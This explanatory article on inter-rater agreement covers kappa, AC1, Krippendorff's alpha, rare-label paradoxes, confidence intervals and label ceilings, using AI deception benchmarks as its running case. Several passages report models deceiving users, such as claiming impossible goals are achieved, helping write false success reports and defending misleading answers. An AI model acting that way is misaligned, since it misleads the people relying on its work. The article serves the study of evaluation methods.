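# Human rater agreement and the limits of AI evaluation: kappa, discarded labels and biased raters

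## How human labels are used to score AI systems

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who independently label the same material give it the same labels. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have measured it for decades, often with kappa, a coefficient that corrects agreement for chance. It matters in artificial intelligence because many properties that developers want to measure cannot be tested automatically. A computer can check whether a program runs, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful or misleading takes judgement. Researchers therefore collect people's judgements as labels and score AI systems against them.

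A rater (also called an annotator, assessor or grader) is a person who labels items, such as answers or transcripts. The reference label is the label that counts as correct in an evaluation. Because people are slow and expensive, a language model, called an LLM judge, often does most of the labelling instead.

### From raw outputs to a published score

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) was designed to measure how often language models deceive people in software work, and it includes every step of the usual process. It has 720 prompts in Chinese and English. In half of them, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof from a handful of tests that a system has no defects. In the other half, the user openly asks for help misleading someone, for instance with a report that says a failed deployment succeeded. Seven models answered every prompt, producing 5,040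 responses.

The researchers then wrote a standard for "deceptive". For the impossible requests, a response counted as deceptive if the model recognised the problem and still presented the goal as achievable. If the model didn't recognise the problem, the response went into a separate category for hallucination or lack of ability. For the dishonest requests, any substantive help counted as deceptive, even with a warning.

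Two researchers independently applied this standard to a sample of 100 responses, 50 of each kind. A third settled their disagreements, and the resulting labels became the reference. Three candidate judges labelled the same 100 responses and matched the reference labels on 88, 89 and 94 of them. Kimi-K2.6, the judge with 94 matches, then labelled the full set. The published score is the share of responses it labelled deceptive. Without any added reward or pressure in the prompt, the score was 49.88% for the impossible requests and 64.29% for the dishonest ones.

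Other teams vary the steps. *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers from Chrome for Developers, recommends that three experts write a rubric together, mark 30 to 50 samples PASS or FAIL with reasons, and settle each label by majority vote. The guide calls the result "ground truth", a common but somewhat misleading term, since a vote only settles which label the developer will use. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), two raters labelled 60 items and resolved their differences into a consensus label. On each of two 30-item sets, a judge then had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 against the consensus, with no more than 15% of its accusations of lying conflicting with the human labels. Small studies may use no judge and compute the score directly from the raters' labels.

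### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

This process produces several percentages that measure different things. In the software benchmark, the two researchers agreed with each other on 92.0% of the responses to impossible requests and 90.0% of the responses to dishonest ones, which helps show whether people can apply the written standard consistently. The 94% for Kimi-K2.6 compares a judge with the reference labels and helps show whether the judge can replace the human raters. The 49.88% describes the AI systems under test. Readers remember this last figure, but any errors in the labels affect it.

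The judge's 94% and the researchers' 92% do not show that the judge is better than a human, because the judge was compared with labels that a third person had already cleaned up, while the two researchers were compared with each other's raw labels. This distinction is easier to see in studies that report the comparisons side by side. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, reports a kappa of 0.54 between two human experts on 100 responses, and 0.52 between the judge and one expert on 320. The similarity suggests that the categories are hard for everyone to apply, and that the judge has no special weakness.

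The judge's rate of disagreement with human labels also limits how precisely the final scores can be interpreted. On the impossible requests, Liu and colleagues report deception rates of 2.50% for GPT-5.5 and 3.33% for Claude-Opus-4.8. Each model gave 120 such responses, so the rates differ by a single response, and the judge disagreed with the human labels on 4 of the 50 responses checked. The order of those two models therefore means very little. Gemini-3.5-Flash had a deception rate of 90.83% on the same requests, and label errors at the rate found in the check could not explain so large a gap.

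### Reliability and validity

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats labelling as a form of measurement and describes it in the terms social scientists use for questionnaires and tests. A team starts with a concept such as deception, defines it explicitly, turns the definition into an instrument (here, instructions and a set of labels), and applies the instrument to items. The labels are reliable if repeating the measurement gives similar results, and valid if they capture the concept the team had in mind.

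Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, meaning that they apply a definition consistently. It doesn't show that the definition is right. Suppose a team that wants to measure deception tells two raters to mark every false statement by a chatbot as deceptive. The raters could follow the instruction perfectly and agree on every item, but their labels would measure falsehood rather than deception, because an honest mistake isn't deceptive in the sense the team meant.

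Artstein's *Inter-annotator Agreement* (2017) treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. If different people following the same guidelines produce inconsistent labels, there is no reason to expect the labels to be correct. Agreement is evidence of reliability only if the guidelines are in writing, the raters come from a well-defined population and work independently, and the sample resembles the rest of the material. Raters who discuss each case may agree because of the conversation rather than the guidelines.

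In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges, partly on tasks where the judge picks the better of two answers. They point out that a judge that always picked the answer shown first would be perfectly consistent across runs but useless. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a milder form of this problem. Both had test–retest reliability above 0.95, but when the researchers showed each pair in both orders, the judges' choices between first and second position departed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

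LLM judges can agree with one another and still disagree with human raters. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, compared three LLM judges with the average score of three human raters. The judges were consistent with one another, but each correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The correlations may be weak partly because the human raters' exact scores on the five-point scale also varied.

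Some published work still treats agreement between raters as evidence that their labels are correct. Two specialists labelled 600 scenarios for *DECOR* (2026), a method for auditing deception. Their overall kappa was 0.870 for the models' reasoning and 0.836 for the models' responses, which the paper cites as support for the "quality and objectivity" of the labels. These figures support the narrower claim that two experts in the same field, working from the same theory of deception, can apply it in nearly the same way. They don't show whether the theory picks out the right cases. Agreement was also uneven, with kappa falling to 0.554 for responses in the education scenarios.

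Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten members of labelling teams. Several said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but that they needed it for outsiders to accept their data. Evidence of validity has to come from elsewhere, such as checking the instructions against an established theory of the concept being labelled, or comparing the labels with other sound measurements of something related.

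### Why raters disagree

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them is tired, misses a sentence or forgets a rule, and would correct the label if someone pointed out the mistake. Even experts make these slips. Two people designed *ArabiGEE* (2026), a scheme for explaining errors in Arabic grammar, and each used it to label 1,000 word pairs. They disagreed on 28% of the pairs and, after reviewing the disagreements together, attributed about 60% of them to oversights.

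Other disagreements arise because the item is unclear. If a chatbot tells a user that it has checked a file, and the transcript contains no trace of the file, even a careful rater may be unable to tell whether the statement is deceptive. An evaluation can allow for this with a "cannot tell" label. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) studied how confidently models defend misleading answers. Its 22 student raters could choose "Deceptive", "Non-deceptive" or "Unclear". The researchers removed the unclear items, as is common, before they scored their judge.

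Raters can also disagree because they apply different standards, even when they read an item with equal care. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a human expert checked an LLM judge's verdicts on a 16-round interaction and disagreed with one. The model under test had cited a source for a metric and then proposed a threshold that was not in the source. Neither the judge nor the expert had overlooked anything, but the judge labeled this falsification, while the expert saw nothing deceptive in proposing a new threshold. In the toxicity dataset *ToxiREX* (2026), differing standards also explained most of the disagreements that remained after raters had corrected their errors, and the raters usually accepted the other reading as valid.

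Raters are more likely to apply different standards when their instructions are vague, because each interprets them in their own way. In an example from Chrome for Developers, one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another takes it to mean bright colours. Human raters and an AI judge can also have different instructions. In *Confidently Deceptive*, human raters had to call a response deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, without inferring intent, while the judge's prompt required evidence of deliberate misleading. A response that misleads by accident is deceptive under the raters' instructions but not under the judge's, so the two could disagree about it even if both followed their instructions perfectly.

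These causes need different fixes. Training and feedback reduce slips, but they cannot supply information that a transcript lacks. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low agreement as worker error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, even though widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was flawed.

When two raters label an item differently, a team needs more data to find out why. It can add raters and look at how they split. If one person in ten dissents, a slip is a likely explanation, while an even split suggests a hard item or competing standards. The team can also give the same rater the same item again after an interval and see whether the label changes. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue for routinely using this test–retest check alongside agreement between raters. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by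 the same group, which found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language research reported one. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, report that Abercrombie and Dinkar's group found raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

### Random error and rater bias

A rater's errors can be random or systematic, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone who uses the labels. Random errors are unpredictable slips that vary from rater to rater and from day to day. Systematic error, or rater bias, is a repeatable departure from the standard the evaluation is meant to apply, and it need not involve prejudice. For example, a rater is biased in this sense if they count every omission as deception when the evaluation counts only deliberate ones. Unclear items can cause either kind of error, since one rater may guess at random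 and another may always answer "no" when in doubt.

Whether a rater's habit counts as a bias depends on the standard used to judge it. Artstein describes a study in which raters read phrases such as "possible early pneumonia" and judged how likely the doctor who wrote them had thought the condition was. Raters with medical training gave higher likelihoods than lay raters did. Doctors write these records for other doctors, so the medical reading is probably closer to what the writer meant. If the question were how a patient would understand the phrase, the lay reading would be the better guide, and the medically trained raters would be the biased group.

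Extra raters help with random error far more than with bias. Suppose three raters each independently mislabel one yes-or-no item in ten. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them mislabel the same item, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or just under 3%. If all three instead misread the instructions in the same way, and this affects one item in ten, the vote is wrong on all of those items, 10% of the total, and the raters agree on every one. Asking them again a week later would not expose the problem either, because a biased rater can be perfectly consistent.

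Even random labelling errors tend to inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour, because there are many more replies without the behaviour to mislabel. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are deceptive, and a single rater mislabels a random 10% of both the deceptive and the non-deceptive replies. On average, the rater catches 45 of the 50 deceptive replies and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so the measured deception rate is 14% when the true rate is 5%.

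### An example with 200 transcripts

The calculations that follow use an invented example. A developer wants to know how often a chatbot deceives its users, and asks two raters to label 200 transcripts independently. The raters answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to whether the reply in each transcript deceives the user. Each table cell gives the number of transcripts with that pair of answers.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Rater B: cannot tell |
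|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Rater A: cannot tell | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The developer plans to turn these labels into reference labels, choose an LLM judge that matches them, and publish a deception rate. It first needs to answer three questions. How high is even a perfect judge likely to score against labels from raters who agree only this often? If the developer drops the transcripts that a rater marked "cannot tell", how does the agreement figure change, and which conversations does the published rate still cover? If the budget covers only Rater A, and the developer tunes the judge or the chatbot itself to Rater A's labels, how much of the final score will reflect deception rather than Rater A's labeling habits?

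## What kappa measures and where it misleads

In the invented example, Raters A and B gave the same answer for 50 + 80 + 10 = 140 of the 200 transcripts, so their observed agreement is 0.70. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because two people who labelled the transcripts without reading them would also agree on some, and how many depends on how often they use each label. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page, describes a panel that reviewed whether a set of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of the cases. Two reviewers who answered at random would agree on 50% of cases if each said "appropriate" half the time, but on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% if each said it 80% of the time. Agreement of 60% could therefore be better or worse than chance, depending on how often the reviewers said "appropriate".

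### Correcting for chance

Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually reached:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Chance agreement for the 200 transcripts depends on how often each rater used each label. Rater A answered "yes" 70 times (35%), "no" 100 times (50%) and "cannot tell" 30 times (15%), and Rater B's totals were the same. If they had labelled independently at these rates, both would have said "yes" on 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 of the transcripts, "no" on 0.25 and "cannot tell" on 0.0225, for a total chance agreement of 0.395. The observed agreement was 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) = 0.305 / 0.605, or about 0.50, meaning the raters reached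 about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

"Chance" here is a baseline for comparison. Using it doesn't mean that Rater A guessed on 40% of the transcripts, and Artstein warns against reading the calculation as a description of how the raters worked.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) describes it as a measure of chance-corrected agreement between two raters on a nominal scale, meaning a set of categories with no order. Two older coefficients use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. S treats every label as equally likely. Scott's pi uses a single set of label frequencies, averaged over both raters, while kappa uses each rater's own frequencies. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) points out that a team can raise S just by adding labels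 that nobody uses. In the example, S is 0.55, but it would be 0.60 if the form had offered a fourth option that neither rater chose.

A single kappa for three labels is a kind of average, and it can hide large differences between them. If the developer compares each label with the other two combined, observed agreement is 0.80 for every label, but kappa is 0.60 for "no", 0.56 for "yes" and 0.22 for "cannot tell". Rater A labelled 30 transcripts "cannot tell", and Rater B gave only 10 of those the same label. As measured by kappa, the raters agree much more on which replies are deceptive than on which transcripts are impossible to judge.

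### Variants for ordered labels, more raters and missing labels

In Cohen's original kappa every disagreement counts the same. On a five-point scale of harm, though, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen published in 1968, gives each pair of labels a distance and compares the average distance between the raters' labels with the average that chance would produce:

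weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

If the developer places "cannot tell" halfway between "yes" and "no", a disagreement between "yes" and "no" counts as 1 and any disagreement involving "cannot tell" counts as 0.5. The raters had 20 disagreements of the first kind and 40 of the second, so the observed disagreement is (20 + 40 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.20. Chance disagreement is 0.4775, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.58.

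The improvement from 0.50 to 0.58 comes entirely from the choice of distances, and that choice is debatable. A rater who says a transcript lacks evidence doesn't necessarily mean that the reply is half deceptive. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that authors publish their weights.

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to several raters by counting the pairs who agree. If two of three raters say "yes" to an item and the third says "no", one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item's agreement is 1/3. Observed agreement is the average over all items. Fleiss calculated chance agreement from the label frequencies of all the raters together, so his coefficient extends Scott's pi, despite its name. Because "kappa" can mean either coefficient, Artstein asks authors to say which one they used.

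Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa but works with any number of raters, and with distances suited to categories, ranks or numerical scores. It also handles missing labels. If only three of five raters labelled an item, alpha still uses the three pairs of labels they produced. A small-sample correction makes alpha slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa when all disagreements count the same. For yes-or-no labels, Rao and Callison-Burch give the difference as (1 − kappa) / (number of items × number of raters). With 100 items, three raters and a kappa of 0.6, the difference is 0.0013, so reporting both adds almost no information.

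The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for labels that fall mostly into one category. It uses Cohen's formula but defines chance agreement differently. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1. The table gives each coefficient for the same 200 transcripts.

| Coefficient | What it adds | Value for the 200 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Chance correction for two raters | 0.504 |
| Weighted kappa | Smaller penalties for milder disagreements | 0.581 |
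| Fleiss' kappa | More than two raters | 0.504 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Missing labels and other kinds of scale | 0.505 |
| Gwet's AC1 | A chance baseline that falls when labels are skewed | 0.570 |

### Rare labels and the kappa paradoxes

Kappa is most controversial when one label is rare, which is common in safety evaluations because most chatbot replies are not deceptive or dangerous. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items, 10 of which have the reference label "yes". An LLM judge finds 5 of those 10 and correctly answers "no" to the remaining 90. Its accuracy is 95%, chance agreement is 0.86 and kappa is 0.64. A judge that answered "no" to everything would still be 90% accurate, but its kappa would be 0. Kappa therefore shows the difference between finding half the cases and finding none much more clearly than accuracy, which differs by only five percentage points.

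The same correction can also produce results that look unfair. In each row below, two raters label 100 items and agree on 90. The 10 disagreements split evenly, so both raters say "yes" equally often.

| Both say "yes" | Raters disagree | Both say "no" | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

In a 1990 paper in a journal of clinical epidemiology, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called it a paradox that observed agreement can be high while kappa is low. They also noted that, for a given level of observed agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters use the labels at different rates. Suppose two raters label 100 items. Both say "yes" to 35, both say "no" to 35 and they disagree on 30, so observed agreement is 0.70. If the disagreements split evenly, each rater says "yes" 50 times,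 chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. If Rater A says "yes" and Rater B says "no" in all 30 disagreements, A says "yes" 65 times and B 35 times. Chance agreement then falls to 0.455 and kappa rises to 0.45.

Artstein and Poesio defend kappa on both counts. They argue that reliable raters should be able to distinguish between the categories, and that when 95% of items belong to one category, raters can agree most of the time without distinguishing anything. They show that when a label and disagreements about it are both rare, kappa is close to a simple proportion. That proportion is the share of items given the rare label by one rater that the other rater labeled the same way. In the middle row of the table, each rater said "yes" to 10 items and the other agreed on 5 of them, so the share is 0.50 and kappa is 0.44. An evaluation of a rare harm depends on raters being able to distinguish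 that harm from other cases, so a low kappa is a fair warning even when they agree on 90% of items.

Their defence of the other result uses two stock analysts, an optimist who usually says "buy" and a pessimist who usually says "sell". They agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, but when both say "buy", the advice deserves more confidence. Cohen's kappa partly reflects this because it uses each rater's own label frequencies. For a team that wants to know whether new raters would reproduce its labels, Artstein and Poesio recommend a coefficient based on shared label frequencies, such as Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa. Fleiss' kappa is 0.40 in both versions of the example with 30 disagreements. The choice of coefficient rarely matters much in practice, and it matters less as the number of raters grows.

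### Gwet's alternative and its critics

As a label becomes rare, chance agreement rises in Cohen's kappa and falls in AC1. Let p be the share of "yes" answers, and suppose that both raters say "yes" equally often. Chance agreement in kappa is p² + (1 − p)², the probability that both say "yes" plus the probability that both say "no". In AC1 it is 2p(1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half. At 5% "yes" answers, chance agreement is 0.905 for kappa and 0.095 for AC1, so the raters in the bottom row of the table, whose kappa was −0.05, have an AC1 of 0.89.

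AC1 is based on the idea that raters agree by luck only on items hard enough to make them guess. If nearly every label is "no", most items were probably easy, so it would be wrong to put most of the agreement down to luck.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a case where it seems sensible to compare kappa with a second coefficient, AC2. Two people read 29 documents about AI evaluations and recorded what each said about eight topics. One topic was whether the document's authors had considered that the model might have trained on the sources behind the test questions. Almost no document mentioned this. The readers gave the same code 79% of the time, but kappa was 0.00, while AC2 was 0.89. The researchers had expected that kappa could be low despite high agreement and set a rule in advance for comparing the two coefficients. They concluded that the category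 was rare and that the low kappa didn't make it unusable. On two other topics, AC2 was only 0.43 and 0.50, below their threshold of 0.6, and they accepted that agreement was poor.

But AC1 is also high for raters who have shown no ability to find the rare cases. The judge that answered "no" to everything has an AC1 of 0.89 and a kappa of 0. The judge that found 5 of the 10 "yes" items has an AC1 of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.64. Angulo and colleagues describe the rare topics in their own data as untested, because their readers agreed mainly on absence and had few chances to agree that a topic was present.

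A similar caution applies to ratings that cluster at one end of a scale. In *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), eight chemists scored 600 exam questions for quality from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.53. Because most ratings were so high, the researchers measured agreement with AC2, which came to 0.913. All 600 questions had already passed a quality screen, so the chemists had few bad ones to disagree about, and the figure mostly shows that they all thought the questions were good. They gave 60 rejected questions a lower average of 3.68, which is some separate evidence that they could recognise weaker material.

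For evaluations of rare behaviour, kappa is usually the more relevant of the two coefficients, but neither replaces the number of items that both raters marked "yes". Collecting more such items is a better remedy. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's advice to choose a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. If raters say "yes" 5% of the time, both say it by chance on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items, so a random sample would need 2,000 items to produce five such agreements. Teams can instead add likely positives to a smaller sample, but the resulting kappa describes that mixture and would be different on ordinary traffic.

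### Correlations, and judges that err in one direction

Studies of LLM judges often report correlations alongside kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch show that five common ones are equal when the labels are yes-or-no, coded as 1 and 0: Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient.

When two raters give yes-or-no labels, phi, the Matthews coefficient, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b are all equal. Phi and the Matthews coefficient are Pearson's formula applied to ones and zeros. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation between ranks. Yes-or-no labels have only two ranks, and replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order doesn't change a Pearson correlation. Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of items. A pair counts towards agreement if both raters said "yes" to the same item and "no" to the other, and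 against it if the raters disagreed on both items in opposite directions. The number of pairs for agreement minus the number against is phi's numerator, and tau-b's correction for ties is phi's denominator.

A paper that reports three of these correlations for yes-or-no verdicts therefore doesn't provide three separate pieces of evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch's audit of 24 papers suggests that this mistake is less common than their warning implies. The papers that reported several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the measures do differ.

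Kappa is closely related to phi. Let D be the number of items where both the human and the judge say "yes" times the number where both say "no", minus the product of the two kinds of disagreement. Let P be the human's "yes" total times the judge's "no" total, and Q the judge's "yes" total times the human's "no" total. Then:

phi = D / √(P × Q)

kappa = D / ((P + Q) / 2)

P and Q are equal only when the human and the judge say "yes" equally often. Otherwise (P + Q) / 2, which kappa divides by, is larger than √(P × Q), which phi divides by, so kappa is closer to zero. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, the human says "yes" to 50% of items and the judge to 60%, and phi is 0.408 while kappa is 0.400. For the judge that found half of the rare cases, phi is 0.69 and kappa is 0.64. A gap between kappa and phi is a sign that the judge says "yes" too often or too seldom compared with the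 human.

This is consistent with Feinstein and Cicchetti's finding that kappa can rise when raters use "yes" at different rates. They held observed agreement constant, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch compare kappa with phi on the same table. In the example with 30 disagreements, moving all of them to one side raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.45 and phi from 0.40 to 0.54, so kappa rose but ended up below phi.

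Neither coefficient shows whether a judge overcounts or undercounts. The judge that found 5 of 10 deceptive replies and raised no false alarms would report a deception rate of 5% when the reference rate is 10%. In another set of 100 replies, a second judge might flag all 5 deceptive replies along with 5 honest ones, and would report 10% when the reference rate is 5%. Kappa is 0.64 for both judges, and their accuracy and phi are also identical, even though their errors push the reported rate in opposite directions. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask authors to publish all four counts, or at least precision, the share of the judge's "yes" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of true "yes" items that it finds. The first judge has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, and these figures are swapped for the second.

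### Pooling different questions

Many evaluations ask several questions about each item. A team can macro-average the results, by computing kappa for each question and taking the mean, or micro-average them, by putting all the answers into one table and computing a single kappa. Micro-averaging can make the agreement look much better than it is.

In the study by Angulo and colleagues, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across eight topics, with a median of 0.21. When they pooled all the answers, kappa was 0.46, higher than for any single topic. Observed agreement, weighted to give partial credit for near misses, was 0.759 either way. Kappa rose because chance agreement fell from an average of 0.693 within topics to 0.554 in the pooled table. Documents rarely mentioned some topics and often mentioned others, so pooling gave the readers credit for telling the rare topics from the common ones. Angulo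 and colleagues treat the per-topic values as their result.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe a checklist with two questions. On the first, the answer is "yes" for 80% of items and kappa is 0.9; on the second, it is "yes" for 5% and kappa is 0.2. The macro-average, which is the mean of the two kappas, is 0.55. They put the pooled kappa, calculated from all the answers together, near 0.85, though it works out at 0.89 if the human and the judge say "yes" equally often. A reader who saw only the pooled kappa would not know that, on the question where "yes" is rare, the judge agreed with the human only slightly more than chance would predict.

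Even for a single question, a high overall agreement figure can hide poor agreement on one kind of item. In a study Artstein took part in, four raters scored how coherent a virtual character's replies were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for replies that addressed the user's question, but for deliberately evasive replies, about half the data, it was 0.097, close to chance. The raters agreed that evasive replies were less coherent than direct ones, which was enough to make the overall figure high, but they did not agree on which evasive replies were more coherent. A deception benchmark that mixes honest and dishonest requests could have the same problem. Liu and colleagues avoided it in their software benchmark by reporting agreement separately for each half.

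### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often describe a kappa as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything above that almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary and offered them as an aid to discussing a worked example. Medical researchers adopted them widely.

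Researchers who study language mostly use a stricter standard, which Artstein and Poesio trace to a 1980 textbook by Klaus Krippendorff. Under its rule, which Jean Carletta reported to computational linguists in 1996, values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 permit tentative conclusions. Krippendorff had described the 0.67 boundary in "highly tentative and cautious" terms, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.8 a low standard. In a 2002 textbook, Kimberly Neuendorf concluded that 0.90 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.80 to most people, with no consensus below that.

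None of these numbers came from a study of how much disagreement is acceptable for a particular use of the labels. The developer's 0.50 is "moderate" by one convention and unusable by the other. After surveying a decade of practice, Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art". The choice of formula can also decide whether a result passes. They constructed a table on which Cohen's kappa is 0.801 and Scott's pi is 0.7995, on opposite sides of the most popular threshold, though they admit that finding one took a lot of experimenting.

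A universal threshold would be hard to justify even with better evidence. Kappa does not separate random error from rater bias, so the same value can come from harmless or damaging disagreements. In simulations by Reidsma and Carletta that Artstein and Poesio discuss, machine-learning systems could learn well from very noisy labels if the disagreements were random, but could fail with highly consistent labels if the disagreements followed a pattern.

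Angulo and colleagues reject the verbal labels for kappa values and instead compare agreement between readers with one reader's consistency on the same task. That reader coded five documents a second time and matched the earlier codes with a kappa of 0.84, far above the 0.00 to 0.35 found between readers. The researchers acknowledge that five documents and one reader make a weak standard, but it at least comes from the same task.

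### How uncertain a kappa is

A kappa from a small sample can be far from the value the same raters would produce on a large one. A confidence interval is more useful here than a test of whether kappa is greater than zero. Cohen called it trivial to know that agreement is better than chance, since researchers normally need much more agreement than that.

When labels are yes-or-no and both raters say "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then 2 × observed agreement − 1, and its standard error is about twice that of the observed agreement. For a kappa of 0.6, observed agreement is 0.8 and the standard error of kappa is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / N), where N is the number of items. Squaring this gives 0.64 / N, the variance that Rao and Callison-Burch derive. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The right-hand column below applies the general large-sample formula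 to the same kappa when only 10% of labels are "yes".

| Items | 95% interval, half the labels "yes" | 95% interval, 10% of labels "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0.22 to 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.76 | 0.33 to 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 0.41 to 0.79 |

With 50 items, the narrower of the two intervals runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. A margin of ±0.05 would require nearly 1,000 items with balanced labels. For the developer's 200 transcripts, with three labels and a kappa of 0.50, the interval is about 0.41 to 0.60.

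These margins matter when a team uses kappa as a pass mark. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* requires a kappa of at least 0.70 on each of two 30-item sets. If the labels were evenly balanced, a judge with a true kappa of 0.5 would pass one set about one time in ten and both about one time in a hundred. The second set makes the test much harder to pass, but a measured kappa of 0.70 on either set alone would be compatible with true values from about 0.44 to 0.96.

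The formula is only a rough guide for samples this small or labels this rare. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the labelled items, with replacement, and recalculates kappa each time. Related labels have to stay together in these draws. If raters answer ten questions about each transcript, one misunderstanding can affect all ten answers, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

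A bootstrap interval can also make kappa look more precise than it is. Angulo and colleagues bootstrapped kappa on their 29 documents and got wide intervals for most topics, such as −0.12 to 0.47 around a kappa of 0.18. For the two topics with a kappa of 0.00, the interval was 0.00 to 0.00, probably because one reader gave every document the same code. Kappa is then 0 in every resample, whatever the other reader did.

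All these intervals describe uncertainty about the items. Two raters are too few to estimate how much kappa would change with different people. Angulo and colleagues note that a single pair of readers can't show whether a definition is unclear or those two people happen to read it differently. The developer with Raters A and B has the same problem.

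## How far agreement between raters limits a score

The developer in the invented example wanted to know how high a perfect judge could score against two raters who agree on only 70% of the transcripts. If the raters' mistakes are independent, the judge can score above 70%, because it agrees with each rater more often than they agree with each other. Either rater's mistakes can cause a disagreement between the two of them, but only one rater's mistakes can cause a disagreement with a perfect judge. Many people assume instead that no system can agree with humans more than humans agree with each other. Google's Chrome for Developers guide repeats this idea: "Your judge cannot be more aligned than the humans who built it." That is wrong as a statement about scores, though it is reasonable as advice to fix a vague rubric before building a judge.

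The belief that rater agreement caps a system's score can lead researchers to spend money on labels they don't need. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes how the creators of SimLex-999, a 2015 dataset of word similarities, collected new labels partly because systems' scores had reached the level of rater agreement on older datasets. The creators took this to mean that the older datasets could not show further progress. If they were mistaken, some of the new labelling was unnecessary.

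### The label ceiling when errors are independent

The label ceiling is the highest score a perfect system could expect against imperfect labels. If half of 100 replies are deceptive and two raters each mislabel a random 10%, then on average both are right about 81 replies and both are wrong about 1, so they agree on 82% and their kappa is 0.64. A judge that made no mistakes would match each rater on the 90 replies that rater labelled correctly, giving it an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0.80. Against a majority vote of three such raters, its accuracy would be 97.2%, since the vote is wrong on 2.8% of replies.

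The relationship between 0.64 and 0.80 is general. Let a be the probability that a rater is right. With yes-or-no labels split evenly, chance agreement is 0.5, so:

kappa between two raters = 2 × (a² + (1 − a)²) − 1 = (2a − 1)²

kappa between a perfect system and one rater = 2a − 1

The ceiling is therefore the square root of the raters' kappa. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the same rule for numerical scores early in the twentieth century. If each rating is a true score with variance V plus a random error with variance E, the correlation between two raters is r = V / (V + E), because they have only the true score in common. A perfect system reports the true score, so its correlation with one rater is V / √(V × (V + E)), which simplifies to √r. An imperfect system whose correlation with the truth is c has an expected correlation of c × √r with a rater, provided its errors are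 unrelated to the rater's.

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives it and points out that adding more items does not reduce it. A larger test set estimates the shrunken correlation more precisely, but that correlation stays just as far below the true one.

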